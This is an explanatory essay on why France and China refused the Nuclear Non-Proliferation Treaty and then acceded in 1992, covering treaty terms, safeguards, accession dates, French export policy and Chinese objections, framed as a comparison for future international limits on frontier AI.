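# Why France and China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and what it suggests for bringing AI powers into limits on AI

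## What the treaty required and when the two countries joined

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The treaty sets no date by which the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 must give up their arsenals, while every other member promises never to acquire such weapons. It had 191 parties in May 2026, according to the Centre for International Law's *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

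The United States and the Soviet Union shaped the treaty's text. Each proposed a draft in 1965, and in August 1967 they submitted separate but identical versions, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 59 other countries signed on the first day the treaty was open for signature. France and China did not, although both had nuclear weapons and were among the five countries the treaty favoured. They were holdouts, meaning states that could join an agreement and whose membership matters to it, but that stay out. Both joined in 1992, within five months of each other.

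The case of France and China is relevant to AI because an agreement to limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) would need to include the states that lead in building it, some of which have resisted binding limits. How far the comparison holds depends first on what the NPT required of France and China, which was much less than it required of most members.

### The unequal promises

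Under Article I, each nuclear-weapon state agrees not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient. It also agrees not to help, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon state agrees not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Article I does not limit the nuclear-weapon states' own arsenals. Nor does it stop one nuclear-weapon state from helping another design a weapon, since the ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states.

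Article VI obliges every party, with or without nuclear weapons, to pursue "negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament and on general disarmament. It sets no deadline and specifies no number of warheads. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice read the article more strictly, as a duty to bring such negotiations to a conclusion, but it also set no deadline. According to the Federation of American Scientists, many members without nuclear weapons objected at the first review conference, in 1975, that the treaty was being carried out one-sidedly, with heavy emphasis on their own obligations and little attention to their rights or to the obligations of the nuclear-weapon states.

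In return for their promise, the non-nuclear-weapon states received assurances about civil nuclear energy. Article IV affirms every party's right to develop it and commits those with the technology to cooperate. Articles V and VII matter little here. Article V promised access to any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, but the IAEA received no requests for them between the 1980 and 1985 review conferences. Article VII preserves the right of regions to set up nuclear-weapon-free zones.

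### Safeguards

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's governing board approved the model safeguards agreement in April 1971. A state first declares its stock of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. It then reports every later change, such as a shipment, the operation of a plant or the opening of a new one, and inspectors check the declarations.

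This system had a large gap, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Short History of the NPT Review Process, 1970-2000* (2019) explains. Inspectors watched declared material in known facilities and did not search for hidden plants. Most of the effort therefore went to Canada, West Germany and Japan, which had large civil nuclear industries and looked less and less likely to build a bomb. In 1991 inspectors acting for the UN Security Council uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, a treaty member, and in 1997 the IAEA approved a protocol that gave its inspectors wider powers. Some members were also slow to let inspectors in. The treaty allows about eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but North Korea, which joined in December 1985, did not sign one until January 1992.

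The treaty does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union volunteered parts of their civil industry for inspection so that industrial countries without nuclear weapons would not bear the burden alone. France and China made similar offers before they joined the treaty. All five had agreements of this kind by the 1990 review conference, and China's took effect in September 1989, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' treaty list. Joining in 1992 therefore required no new inspections in France or China.

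The treaty did impose a legal duty on their exports. Article III also forbids every party, including nuclear-weapon states, to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. Suppliers disagreed for years about what this required when the buyer had not joined the treaty. Canada and the United States argued that the buyer had to place all its nuclear material under safeguards, while others held that safeguards on the exported items were enough, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

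Under the stricter position, called full-scope safeguards, a supplier exports nuclear goods only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection. Under the looser one, a country could buy an inspected reactor from abroad and still run its own uninspected plant. Several members pointed out in 1975 that this gave countries outside the treaty better terms than its parties had. The United States wrote the full-scope rule into its export law in 1978. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls, adopted it in April 1992. France was a founding member, so it accepted the rule about four months before it joined the NPT.

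### Amendment, withdrawal and the 25-year decision

The treaty is very difficult to amend. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Even then, it applies only to states that ratify it. Before 1992, three nuclear-weapon states could each block an amendment, while France and China had no vote because they were outside the treaty. After they joined, all five could block one.

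Leaving is easier, since Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended it that June and revived it in 2003.

The same article required a conference in 1995, twenty-five years after the NPT entered into force, to decide by majority whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Only parties to the treaty could take part in the decision.

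### Who counts as a nuclear-weapon state

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. France had exploded its first device in the Algerian desert in February 1960, and China had done so at its Lop Nur site in October 1964, so both qualified when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Neither had to apply for the status, and no existing member could vote to deny it. If France or China had signed then, it would have joined with the same legal standing as the United States.

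States that did not qualify as nuclear-weapon states had a much harder choice. India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974, too late to qualify, so it could join only by renouncing nuclear weapons. It never joined. South Africa built six nuclear devices and dismantled them before joining in July 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet strategic warheads on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, and in May 1992 they committed to joining as non-nuclear-weapon states.

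France and China could join the treaty and keep their nuclear arsenals, and any explanation of why they eventually joined has to start from that fact. Membership would oblige them not to spread nuclear weapons, to require safeguards on their nuclear exports and to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. They had objected mainly to the treaty's inequality and to the dominance of the two superpowers.

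### From first test to accession

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1960 | France explodes its first nuclear device |
| October 1964 | China explodes its first nuclear device |
| 1 January 1967 | Cut-off date for the status of nuclear-weapon state |
| 1 July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature |
| 5 March 1970 | The NPT enters into force and closes for signature |
| August–September 1990 | France and China attend the fourth review conference as observers |
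| June 1991 | France announces that it will join |
| August 1991 | Premier Li Peng states that China agrees in principle to join |
| 29 December 1991 | The Standing Committee of China's legislature approves accession |
| 9 March 1992 | China deposits its instrument of accession in London |
| 3 August 1992 | France deposits its instruments in London and Washington |

France and China acceded to the NPT, although newspapers often wrote that they "signed" it. The treaty was open for signature only until it entered into force, according to the US government's 2003 status list, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Original signatories signed first and ratified later. A state that joins later accedes by depositing a single document with the same legal effect as ratification. Article IX allows any state to do this at any time, and the treaty binds that state from the day of the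 deposit.

China's lawmakers therefore approved the treaty before China became a member. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pact Gets OK of Lawmakers* reported the December vote and described China as the last of the five declared nuclear powers to accept the treaty's terms. This was premature, since France had announced that it intended to join but had not yet acceded. In February 1992 the British government still listed both countries as intending to join, according to Hansard's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, an entry in the official record of Parliament.

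China joined the NPT on 9 March 1992, though some published accounts give 11 March. The treaty has three depositaries, the governments that keep its official papers, and China lodged a document with each. One deposit is enough to make a state a party, so the earliest date counts. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *First Supplementary List of Ratifications, Accessions, Withdrawals, Etc., for 1992* (1992) dates the London deposit to 9 March. Its *Third Supplementary List of Ratifications, Accessions, Withdrawals, Etc., for 1992* (1992) and the American status list both date the Washington deposit to 17 March. Lists of parties usually put the Moscow deposit on 12 March, so none of the three matches 11 March.

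A British minister gave Parliament that date later in the year, in Hansard's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992). The US State Department's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992) used the same date, even though Washington had received its own copy eight days after London.

The French date is simpler because France deposited its instruments in London and Washington on the same day, 3 August. The Washington deposit took place at a ceremony in the State Department. The registration in the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1993) gives the same date, with the proviso that the London deposit was the one that counted.

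China attached a long statement to its accession, in which it described non-proliferation as a step towards the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. It called on the countries with the largest arsenals to take the lead by halting the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and making drastic cuts. It also urged all nuclear-weapon states to renounce first use and withdraw any nuclear weapons stationed abroad. None of these demands was a condition of China's membership. The British record labels the text a "statement", while the same volume marks Czechoslovakia's qualifications to two European conventions as "reservations", the legal term for an attempt to exclude or change an obligation.

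Beijing ended the statement by declaring that Taiwan's 1968 signature and January 1970 ratification of the NPT were null and void. The government on Taiwan still held China's seat at the United Nations when the treaty opened, and it had taken both steps in China's name. The United States continued to regard the authorities on Taiwan as bound by the treaty's obligations, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

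### A treaty that started without them

The treaty would enter into force once the three depositaries and forty other signatories had ratified it. It did not need all five nuclear powers, so France and China could not delay it by refusing to join. Membership then grew steadily, from 97 parties at the end of 1975 to 133 ten years later, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. In July 1991, when France and China were still outside the treaty, the British government counted 142 parties, as recorded in Hansard (1991).

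By the time China acceded, the treaty had been in operation for 22 years, had an inspection system and had gone through four review conferences. But by staying out, France and China had delayed the participation of all five nuclear-weapon states and their own binding promise not to help others get the bomb.

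## Why France refused to join

France rejected the NPT on principle, although it would have been one of the states the treaty favoured. Maurice Couve de Murville, foreign minister under President Charles de Gaulle, accepted that the spread of nuclear weapons to more and more countries would be dangerous, but thought it far more important that the countries which already had them stop production and destroy their stocks. In his view, the draft treaty banned the bomb for countries that mostly could not build one, and left the nuclear powers free to build more. He saw the result as "only a strengthening of the monopolies of the great powers". Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* takes these words from a statement that the French embassy in Washington sent to an American conference in March 1967.

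A year later, the French Foreign Ministry gave its diplomats much the same explanation in *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), a confidential memorandum dated 3 April. The memorandum stressed how far the Americans and Soviets had settled the text between themselves. They had turned down Indian and Swedish proposals to make the treaty's survival depend on progress in disarmament, and in January 1968 they had presented their partners with a finished article on inspections. The memorandum called this joint control the main reason for French reservations. It also said the treaty was no real measure of disarmament and would "consolidate nuclear monopolies and legalize discrimination between States".

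France complained on other countries' behalf that the treaty was discriminatory. It also complained of a monopoly, and this concerned its own position, because French officials saw the treaty as a way for the two superpowers to run the world together. According to Soutou (2011), in *La France et la non-prolifération nucléaire*, de Gaulle also thought the treaty unrealistic because he believed that in the long run nobody could stop a determined country from getting the bomb.

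France objected to a treaty that divided states into two classes, but de Gaulle would not negotiate alongside states without nuclear weapons. Most of the negotiations took place in Geneva, in an eighteen-nation disarmament committee that first met in 1962 under American and Soviet chairmen. France had a seat but left it empty. *A project that, in its letter if not its spirit*, the historian Jonathan Hunt's introduction to the French papers of the 1960s for the Wilson Center, explains that de Gaulle dismissed nuclear disarmament talks that included anyone except the nuclear powers, and the Geneva committee included eight neutral and non-aligned countries.

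### Interests behind the principle

When de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958, he put immense effort into building an independent nuclear force. Soutou considers this the main reason France refused both the NPT and the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The explanation fits the 1963 treaty better than the NPT. France still needed to test in the open air, so the ban would have halted its programme. The NPT, by contrast, placed no limit on a nuclear-weapon state's tests or arsenal.

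Francis Perrin, the High Commissioner for Atomic Energy, made a similar point to Couve de Murville at the time. France had only low-powered weapons and expected to need several more years to develop a thermonuclear weapon (hydrogen bomb). Perrin (1967), in *French foreign policy in terms of atomic armaments*, observed that signing would still give France full standing as a nuclear power. France exploded its first thermonuclear device in 1968, the year the treaty opened for signature. The unfinished arsenal therefore helps to explain France's general suspicion of arms control, but no clause of the NPT threatened that arsenal.

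Part of that suspicion came from the way the United States had treated France. The McMahon Act, an American law of 1946, barred military nuclear help to countries that did not yet have the bomb. Britain later obtained a cooperation agreement, while France received nothing comparable even after its first test in 1960. Soutou describes this as a major irritation that contributed to both French refusals.

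European treaties had also threatened the French programme. The treaty for a common European army, signed in 1952, would have limited each member to 500 grams of plutonium a year, when a bomb takes between five and ten kilograms. The French parliament rejected the treaty in 1954. An early plan for Euratom, the atomic energy community of six European countries, would have banned military work, but negotiators later removed the ban. Both restrictions were intended largely to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, but under the principle of equal rights, France would have had to accept them too. After these disputes, French leaders who still remembered the defeat of 1940 came to equate nuclear weapons with national independence.

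From 1970, after a rapprochement between Presidents Richard Nixon and Georges Pompidou, American experts helped France make its warheads safer, and later smaller and more resistant to missile defences. The help was limited. The Americans mainly told French scientists which of their own lines of research looked most promising. But France stayed outside the NPT for two more decades, so the earlier American refusal to help cannot by itself explain why it stayed out so long.

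Civil nuclear energy gave France a reason to sign. France bought enriched uranium and plutonium abroad, on condition that it use them only for peaceful purposes. Perrin expected suppliers to drop these conditions gradually if France signed, and thought that Canada in particular would no longer need to insist on controls over its uranium. Refusing could make some supplies harder to get. Phénix, a prototype reactor designed to produce more plutonium than it consumed, needed about a tonne of plutonium in 1970–71, and Perrin expected a severe shortage until 1974.

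France also worried about inspections while the treaty's article on safeguards was still unsettled. A French ambassador told a foreign government that France would not accept IAEA safeguards on its own facilities, according to the summary of a telegram in *Pages 69-70 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023). The final treaty did not require it to. Signing would have put France at little or no practical disadvantage over its arsenal, fuel supply or inspections, and its remaining objection was political.

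### The advice of 1967 and 1968

When Perrin wrote his note on 28 February 1967, the government had already decided not to sign "for reasons of general policy". He did not contest the decision. He set out the benefits France would lose by not signing and advised the minister on how to refuse without doing damage.

Perrin argued first that France had a direct interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. He named India, Israel, Japan, Sweden and West Germany as states that might try within a few years. He thought each new nuclear power would reduce the prestige France had gained, and would hurt French prestige much more than American or Soviet prestige. Some French people welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons, either because the Americans opposed it or because it would seem to justify the French bomb. Perrin thought this view ignored the national interest.

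He therefore urged the government not to attack the treaty in public and, above all, not to encourage countries such as West Germany in their hesitation to sign. He said France should declare on its own that it would not give nuclear weapons to any country that lacked them or help such a country make them.

Perrin also recommended a promise never to use nuclear weapons against countries that had renounced them. He argued that France would lose nothing by this, even in a war with West Germany. France could still use short-range nuclear weapons against a German army on French soil. Bombing German cities would almost certainly bring the United States into the war against France, so threatening to bomb them would deter nobody.

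In March 1968 the French Foreign Ministry considered a resolution that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted the UN Security Council to adopt alongside the treaty. The three countries intended it to reassure states that gave up nuclear weapons. If anyone attacked or threatened such a state with nuclear weapons, the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, would have to act immediately.

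The French Foreign Ministry's *Non-proliferation treaty* (1968) lists ten objections from the ministry's lawyers. Most concerned the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council act against a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The resolution added a "threat of aggression", and the lawyers thought this amounted to amending the Charter without following the amendment procedure. They also warned that a state could use the new term to justify a preventive war. The Charter required the Council to judge each case on its facts, so the Council could not decide in advance what would count as a threat.

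Other objections were more political. The resolution treated permanent members with nuclear weapons differently from those without, and states that signed the NPT differently from those that did not. It gave less weight to conventional wars, which had endangered peace far more often since 1945. It also gave the non-nuclear states no new guarantee, because the permanent members remained completely free to decide what to do.

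France could veto the resolution. The other permanent members of the Security Council had sponsored it or, in the case of the government on Taiwan, were likely to welcome it. Abstaining would not exempt France, since Council decisions bind every UN member. At the end of March, French Foreign Ministry officials considered a veto in *Guarantees for non-nuclear-weapon States* (1968). They thought the resolution's legal defects, the pressure on states to sign the NPT and the resolution's anti-Chinese character would justify one. They also saw a particular danger for a middle-sized nuclear power. If France ever needed nuclear weapons to hold off a country with stronger conventional forces, that country could denounce it as a potential nuclear aggressor.

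The officials nevertheless preferred to abstain. A veto would have put France in a difficult position with the non-nuclear states, most of which supported the resolution's purpose even if they found its content disappointing. It would also have forced France to say whether it would promise not to use nuclear weapons against them. Perrin had recommended that promise a year earlier, but the officials assumed the government was not ready to make it. They wrote that abstention would surprise nobody, and that the French delegate could add that France did not consider itself bound by any change to the Charter.

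### The pledge to act as a party

The UN General Assembly approved the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, and France was among 21 states that abstained. Armand Bérard, the French representative, said that for France the real issue was effective nuclear disarmament. France would not sign the treaty, but it would neither condemn it nor advise others to join. He added that France didn't want nuclear weapons to spread any more than anyone else did, and that it would behave "exactly as the States which decide to adhere to" the treaty.

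This pledge to act as a party followed Perrin's advice on the spread of nuclear weapons. The French Foreign Ministry's *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968) records no promise in the speech about using them. Ministry officials noted that nobody had criticised the French position during the debate. The nuclear powers were satisfied with the pledge, and delegates from several non-nuclear states approved of French arguments they did not dare make themselves. A week later, a British minister told the House of Commons that France had given the same assurance in the Security Council (UK Parliament, 1968).

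The pledge required France to give up little, and it removed most of the reasons other countries had to press it to sign. It also left France the sole judge of its own conduct, even on nuclear exports, where treaty members had a legal duty.

### The German question

Historians disagree about whether the French objections were sincere. In 1954, West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and the NPT would turn that promise into a broader commitment, owed to the Soviet bloc as well as to its allies. France could welcome that commitment even while denouncing the treaty.

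Hunt believes that the French government passed up a "golden opportunity" to wreck the treaty in the Security Council because it hoped West Germany's non-nuclear status would become permanent. It also wanted to protect its supply of the American nuclear material on which its civil programme relied.

Soutou rejects the charge of hypocrisy, although he thinks American officials believed it in 1967. He points out that de Gaulle often said West Germany could build a bomb with or without the NPT. The West German coalition formed in December 1966 accepted the treaty in principle because it wanted better relations with the Soviet Union. De Gaulle saw this as a setback to his plan for a Europe that could defend itself without the United States.

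The documents leave little doubt that senior French officials did not want West Germany to have nuclear weapons. Perrin warned that a German bomb, added to Germany's stronger economy and larger conventional forces, would end France's political dominance among the six members of the European Communities. He also warned that it could revive the Cold War and even start a world war in Europe. In a 1960 letter that Hunt describes, Couve de Murville had argued for keeping Euratom's controls on uranium because they helped to enforce Germany's renunciation of nuclear weapons. According to Soutou, de Gaulle's first foreign policy decision, in June 1958, was to stop nuclear negotiations with West Germany and Italy.

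The evidence that this interest decided whether France would use its veto is much weaker. The officials who weighed a veto in March 1968 gave their reasons at some length and did not mention West Germany's status. They wrote about relations with the non-nuclear states and about an awkward debate over the use of nuclear weapons. They also did not mention American fuel supplies, which Perrin had discussed a year earlier as a reason to avoid open hostility to the treaty.

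The April memorandum also supports Hunt less than his description of it suggests. He lists the German question among the elements that shaped the French attitude and writes that the treaty would deepen West Germany's dependence on France. In the translated text, the officials do give the German question an exceptional place in the negotiations, but they describe Germany's renunciation as the Soviet Union's main objective. They do not mention any dependence on France, and they identify superpower control as the main reason for French reservations. Officials can still leave a motive out of an internal memorandum because all their colleagues take it for granted, especially if it would offend a close ally.

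Soutou's argument also has limits. De Gaulle believed that the treaty could not stop a determined Germany, but this does not show that he would have regretted an extra obstacle. His disappointment over European defence is better evidence, but only of his own views, and Perrin and Couve de Murville may have wanted something from the treaty that he did not.

On balance, the papers support Hunt's account of what French officials hoped West Germany would do, and Soutou's account of why France refused to sign. The two positions were compatible because the NPT would bind West Germany whether or not France joined. The Soviet Union was insisting on West German membership, and its premier, Alexei Kosygin, had said that West Germany would sign "whether it liked it or not". France could therefore stay outside the treaty, keep objecting to it, and still benefit from it. Michel Debré, a former prime minister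 under de Gaulle, expressed the caution behind this position in a letter to de Gaulle in August 1968, writing that France should have a free hand but had to understand the limits of its place in the world.

### Nuclear exports and the pledge

France already had a mixed record when it made the pledge. Perrin claimed that it had refused since 1958 to help other countries build nuclear weapons. But in October 1956 an earlier government agreed to help Israel build a reactor and a plutonium extraction plant, which led to the reactor at Dimona and the Israeli bomb. De Gaulle ordered this cooperation to end, but Soutou finds that officials, scientists and companies stalled, probably without telling him everything, and that the work continued beyond 1961.

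France's commercial interest in nuclear exports grew during the 1970s. It set out to master every stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, from mining uranium to extracting plutonium from used fuel. By the end of the decade it was the only country apart from the United States and the Soviet Union that could guarantee buyers of its reactors every kind of fuel. The rise in oil prices in 1973–74 gave France another reason to sell, because nuclear contracts in the Middle East could help pay for oil.

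Between 1974 and 1976 Iraq negotiated to buy a 70-megawatt French reactor, later known as Osirak. The reactor ran on uranium enriched to 93 per cent, which can be used directly in a weapon. France was to supply more than 50 kilograms a year, enough for four or five bombs. The final agreement of September 1976 provided for IAEA inspections, but Soutou argues that Iraq could have seized a quarterly delivery of 13 kilograms for a test explosion, or used the reactor to make plutonium. Israeli aircraft bombed the site in 1981. In 1976 France also contracted to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel.

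The pledge set a low standard, though these sales look hard to reconcile with it. Iraq had ratified the NPT in 1969, so a member of the treaty could lawfully have sold it an inspected reactor. Pakistan was not a member, but on the looser reading of Article III, a member could have sold it an inspected plant too. Two members made similar deals. Italy sold Iraq equipment for extracting plutonium in 1978, and West Germany agreed to supply eight reactors and a reprocessing plant to Brazil, which had refused to join. The French contracts show how much the treaty allowed as well as how loosely France read its promise.

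French policy began to change before the Iraqi and Pakistani deals were complete. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 had shown that IAEA controls were not enough, and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who became president that year, worried more about proliferation than his predecessor had. In December 1974 he agreed to join secret talks among the main nuclear exporters in London. There, seven years after Bérard's speech, France agreed for the first time to follow the letter of the NPT's export rules as well as their spirit, using the same list of sensitive goods as the treaty's members.

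In September 1976 Giscard created a council on foreign nuclear policy, which brought together the prime minister and the ministers concerned under his authority. The council followed controversy over deals with South Africa and Pakistan, according to *Projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité sur la non-prolifération* (Cabanel, 1992), a report to the French Senate on the bill to join the NPT. On 11 October the council declared that France would not favour the spread of nuclear weapons and would strengthen the safeguards on its exports. It also insisted that France would keep control of its export policy.

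The council gave the more cautious Foreign Ministry a regular hearing at the top of government, and it soon blocked sales, though deliveries to Iraq continued. In October 1976 it refused to sell Iran a plant like the one France had sold to Pakistan a few months earlier, even though Iran belonged to the NPT and Pakistan did not. In 1978 France decided not to deliver the equipment for the Pakistani plant, after Pakistan rejected a redesign that would have kept the plant from producing weapons-grade plutonium. By then Pakistan had apparently received the plans.

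Soutou connects the change to a new view of proliferation among French leaders. They began to accept that more nuclear powers would leave the superpowers' dominance intact and would diminish a middle power such as France. Perrin had written almost exactly this in 1967. French officials also remained concerned about West Germany, whose government they suspected of quietly favouring some proliferation to reduce the value of France's nuclear status. In June 1977 Giscard offered Chancellor Helmut Schmidt cooperation in civil nuclear energy if West Germany adopted the French export guidelines.

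France still refused to make full-scope safeguards a condition of its sales. Cabanel gives the official reasons. French officials feared that the rule would restrict legal trade and push developing countries to cooperate with one another or with China, with nobody able to control the results. They also thought that heavy demands could lead countries to build their own enrichment and reprocessing plants, outside any inspection. They preferred to judge each sale separately.

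France also had a commercial motive. According to Soutou, French officials suspected the Americans of using the rule as a pretext to hold back France's nuclear industry, and they grew more suspicious when President Jimmy Carter campaigned against extracting plutonium from used fuel. In early 1978 the French government considered accepting the rule in return for compensation. Soutou could not establish what compensation it had in mind or what became of the idea, because he was refused access to the presidential archives. France finally accepted the rule in September 1991.

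The refusal did not clearly break France's pledge to act like a member, because the pledge let France follow the least demanding interpretation of Article III that any member defended.

### Mitterrand's conditions for disarmament talks

France had told the United Nations in 1968 that nuclear disarmament was the real task. It did not offer to go first. On 28 September 1983 President François Mitterrand told the General Assembly what would have to happen before France joined talks on reducing strategic nuclear weapons, as Cabanel records:

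- The large gap between conventional forces in Europe, which chemical and biological weapons made wider, would have to narrow.
- The competition in weapons against missiles, submarines and satellites would have to end.
- The superpowers would have to correct the difference in size and kind between their arsenals and those of the other nuclear powers.

France's conditions followed from its view of its nuclear force as a small deterrent for national survival. Better missile defences or anti-submarine weapons could make such a force useless long before they threatened a superpower's arsenal. Mitterrand distinguished between a country that might use the bomb to establish its power and one that might have to use it to survive.

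These conditions also put French disarmament a long way off, because France could do little by itself to bring any of them about. By 1988 the foreign minister, Roland Dumas, was telling the United Nations that disarmament should also cover conventional weapons, since a conventional war could be just as deadly, whereas Bérard had originally complained that the NPT did too little about nuclear weapons in particular.

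Mitterrand's three conditions applied to disarmament talks, and France never made them conditions for joining the NPT. He repeated all three, in slightly different words, in the June 1991 arms control plan that announced France's decision to join. France could join and still keep the conditions because the treaty set no date for disarmament.

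## Why China refused to join

China, like France, objected that the NPT protected a superpower monopoly, but it used much harsher language and did not promise to behave like a member. On 13 June 1968, the day after the UN General Assembly approved the treaty, the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily called it "a big plot and a big fraud". Peking Review (1968), a Beijing weekly for foreign readers, printed the commentary in English.

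In the 1960s, Chinese leaders argued that the world would be safer if more countries had nuclear weapons. By 1985, China had dropped that argument, joined the IAEA and promised not to help other countries get nuclear weapons, but it did not join the treaty until 1992.

### The charge of superpower monopoly

The main objection in People's Daily was that the treaty restricted only countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union could keep producing and stockpiling weapons and add to their nuclear bases. They did not even promise to refrain from using nuclear weapons against countries that had none. Those countries would give up the right to develop nuclear weapons in self-defence and accept restrictions on civil nuclear energy. The newspaper called this a "thoroughly unequal treaty". Chinese readers knew the term "unequal treaty" from the agreements that foreign powers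 had forced on China in the nineteenth century.

Most of this accurately described the treaty, although the commentary left out the duty to negotiate on disarmament and the right to civil nuclear energy. France had made much the same complaint about inequality. France and China differed more over the superpowers' aims.

People's Daily described the treaty as part of a plan to encircle China. It said the Security Council guarantee that the treaty's sponsors offered would turn other countries into "protectorates" and extend a nuclear umbrella to India and other neighbours of China. The suspicion was more than propaganda, since French officials had also thought the guarantee was anti-Chinese.

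The newspaper also mocked the rule that only forty other countries had to ratify the treaty for it to take effect, and saw the low number as a sign that the superpowers were in decline.

China objected to the superpowers cooperating at all, so their disarmament probably would not have satisfied Beijing at the time. The Soviet foreign minister offered to discuss limits on strategic nuclear weapons with the United States, a small step towards what critics of the NPT were demanding. On 8 July, soon after the offer, a second commentary in People's Daily dismissed it as another fraud. The commentary, also in Peking Review (1968), argued that the talks would leave nuclear threats in place and free the United States to fight harder in Vietnam. It counted the NPT among four American-Soviet bargains struck within ten days in June, and called the two countries' policy "nuclear colonialism".

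### Nuclear threats and the 1963 test ban

China had strong reasons to distrust both superpowers. *A Gradual Convergence*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, cites a historian's count of seven American threats to use nuclear weapons against China during the 1950s. The threats came during the Korean War, over possible Chinese intervention in Indochina, and in crises over islands near Taiwan. In the mid-1950s, Mao Zedong decided that China needed its own bomb.

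In October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China develop and produce nuclear weapons, and it then sent equipment, short-range missiles and experts, according to Nanthasakulkarn's *China and Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2010). By 1960 the two governments were quarrelling over ideology, their border and Soviet overtures to the United States, and Moscow withdrew its help partway through China's programme. France, by contrast, had resented an ally that would not share its nuclear knowledge.

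When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963, China was about a year away from its first test, which would take place in the atmosphere. Chinese leaders believed the superpowers were trying to stop China's nuclear programme, and regarded the ban as a conspiracy to limit countries like China while the superpowers improved their own arsenals.

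China's leaders argued for wider possession of nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. Premier Zhou Enlai said in 1961 that nuclear war would become less likely if all countries had nuclear weapons. In a statement published in August 1963, the government argued more narrowly that nuclear weapons endangered peace in the hands of imperialist countries but helped it in the hands of socialist ones, so more socialist nuclear powers would make the world safer as long as the imperialists refused to ban the bomb. *A Gradual Convergence* observes that this rhetoric was aimed more at American and Soviet efforts to stop the Chinese bomb than at making a general case for proliferation.

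In 1968 People's Daily described the NPT as even more outrageous than the 1963 test ban, although the NPT was much less of a threat to China's own weapons programme, and to France's. Fear of being denied the bomb explains China's anger at the test ban but not at the NPT, because by 1968 China already had the bomb.

### Taiwan and the seat at the United Nations

The People's Republic had no part in writing the NPT, and did not take over China's UN seat from Taiwan's government until October 1971. In the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016), Sha, a Chinese disarmament ambassador in the 1990s, gives this exclusion as a reason for the refusal. He recalls that other countries had negotiated, signed and ratified the treaty before Beijing entered the United Nations, so "Why should we join?" Beijing felt no responsibility for agreements it had not helped to make.

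Sha links China's view of the treaty to its long isolation. The United States and its allies had kept China under sanctions for decades, and Washington did not establish diplomatic relations with Beijing until 1979. In his account, Chinese officials saw the Western countries as imperialist powers that had invaded and bullied China, and they distrusted every institution those countries had created. They regarded the IAEA as a "watchdog" for the interests of developed countries. Sha puts China's entry into the IAEA four years too early and its accession to the NPT a year too late, so his interview is more useful as evidence of what officials thought than for its dates.

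Beijing could have joined the NPT while it was excluded from the United Nations. Any state could sign in Moscow, London or Washington, and both the Soviet Union and Britain recognised the People's Republic. East Germany, which was also outside the United Nations, signed in Moscow. But Taiwan's government also claimed to act for China in the treaty, and Beijing would have had to either tolerate that claim or dispute it, which is what it did when it joined in 1992.

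The Taiwan question helps explain why China was absent from the negotiations and saw the treaty as other countries' business, but there is little evidence that it was the deciding reason China refused to join. Neither of the 1968 commentaries mentions Taiwan, and China stayed outside the NPT for two decades after Beijing took over the UN seat.

### Third World solidarity or Chinese interests

Scholars disagree about how seriously to take China's stated principles. Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, links the refusal to a foreign policy that opposed domination by any great power, with China siding with Third World countries against the American and Soviet monopoly. *A Gradual Convergence* treats the universal principles as a disguise for Chinese interests and ranks ideology well below the wish to develop nuclear weapons without constraints.

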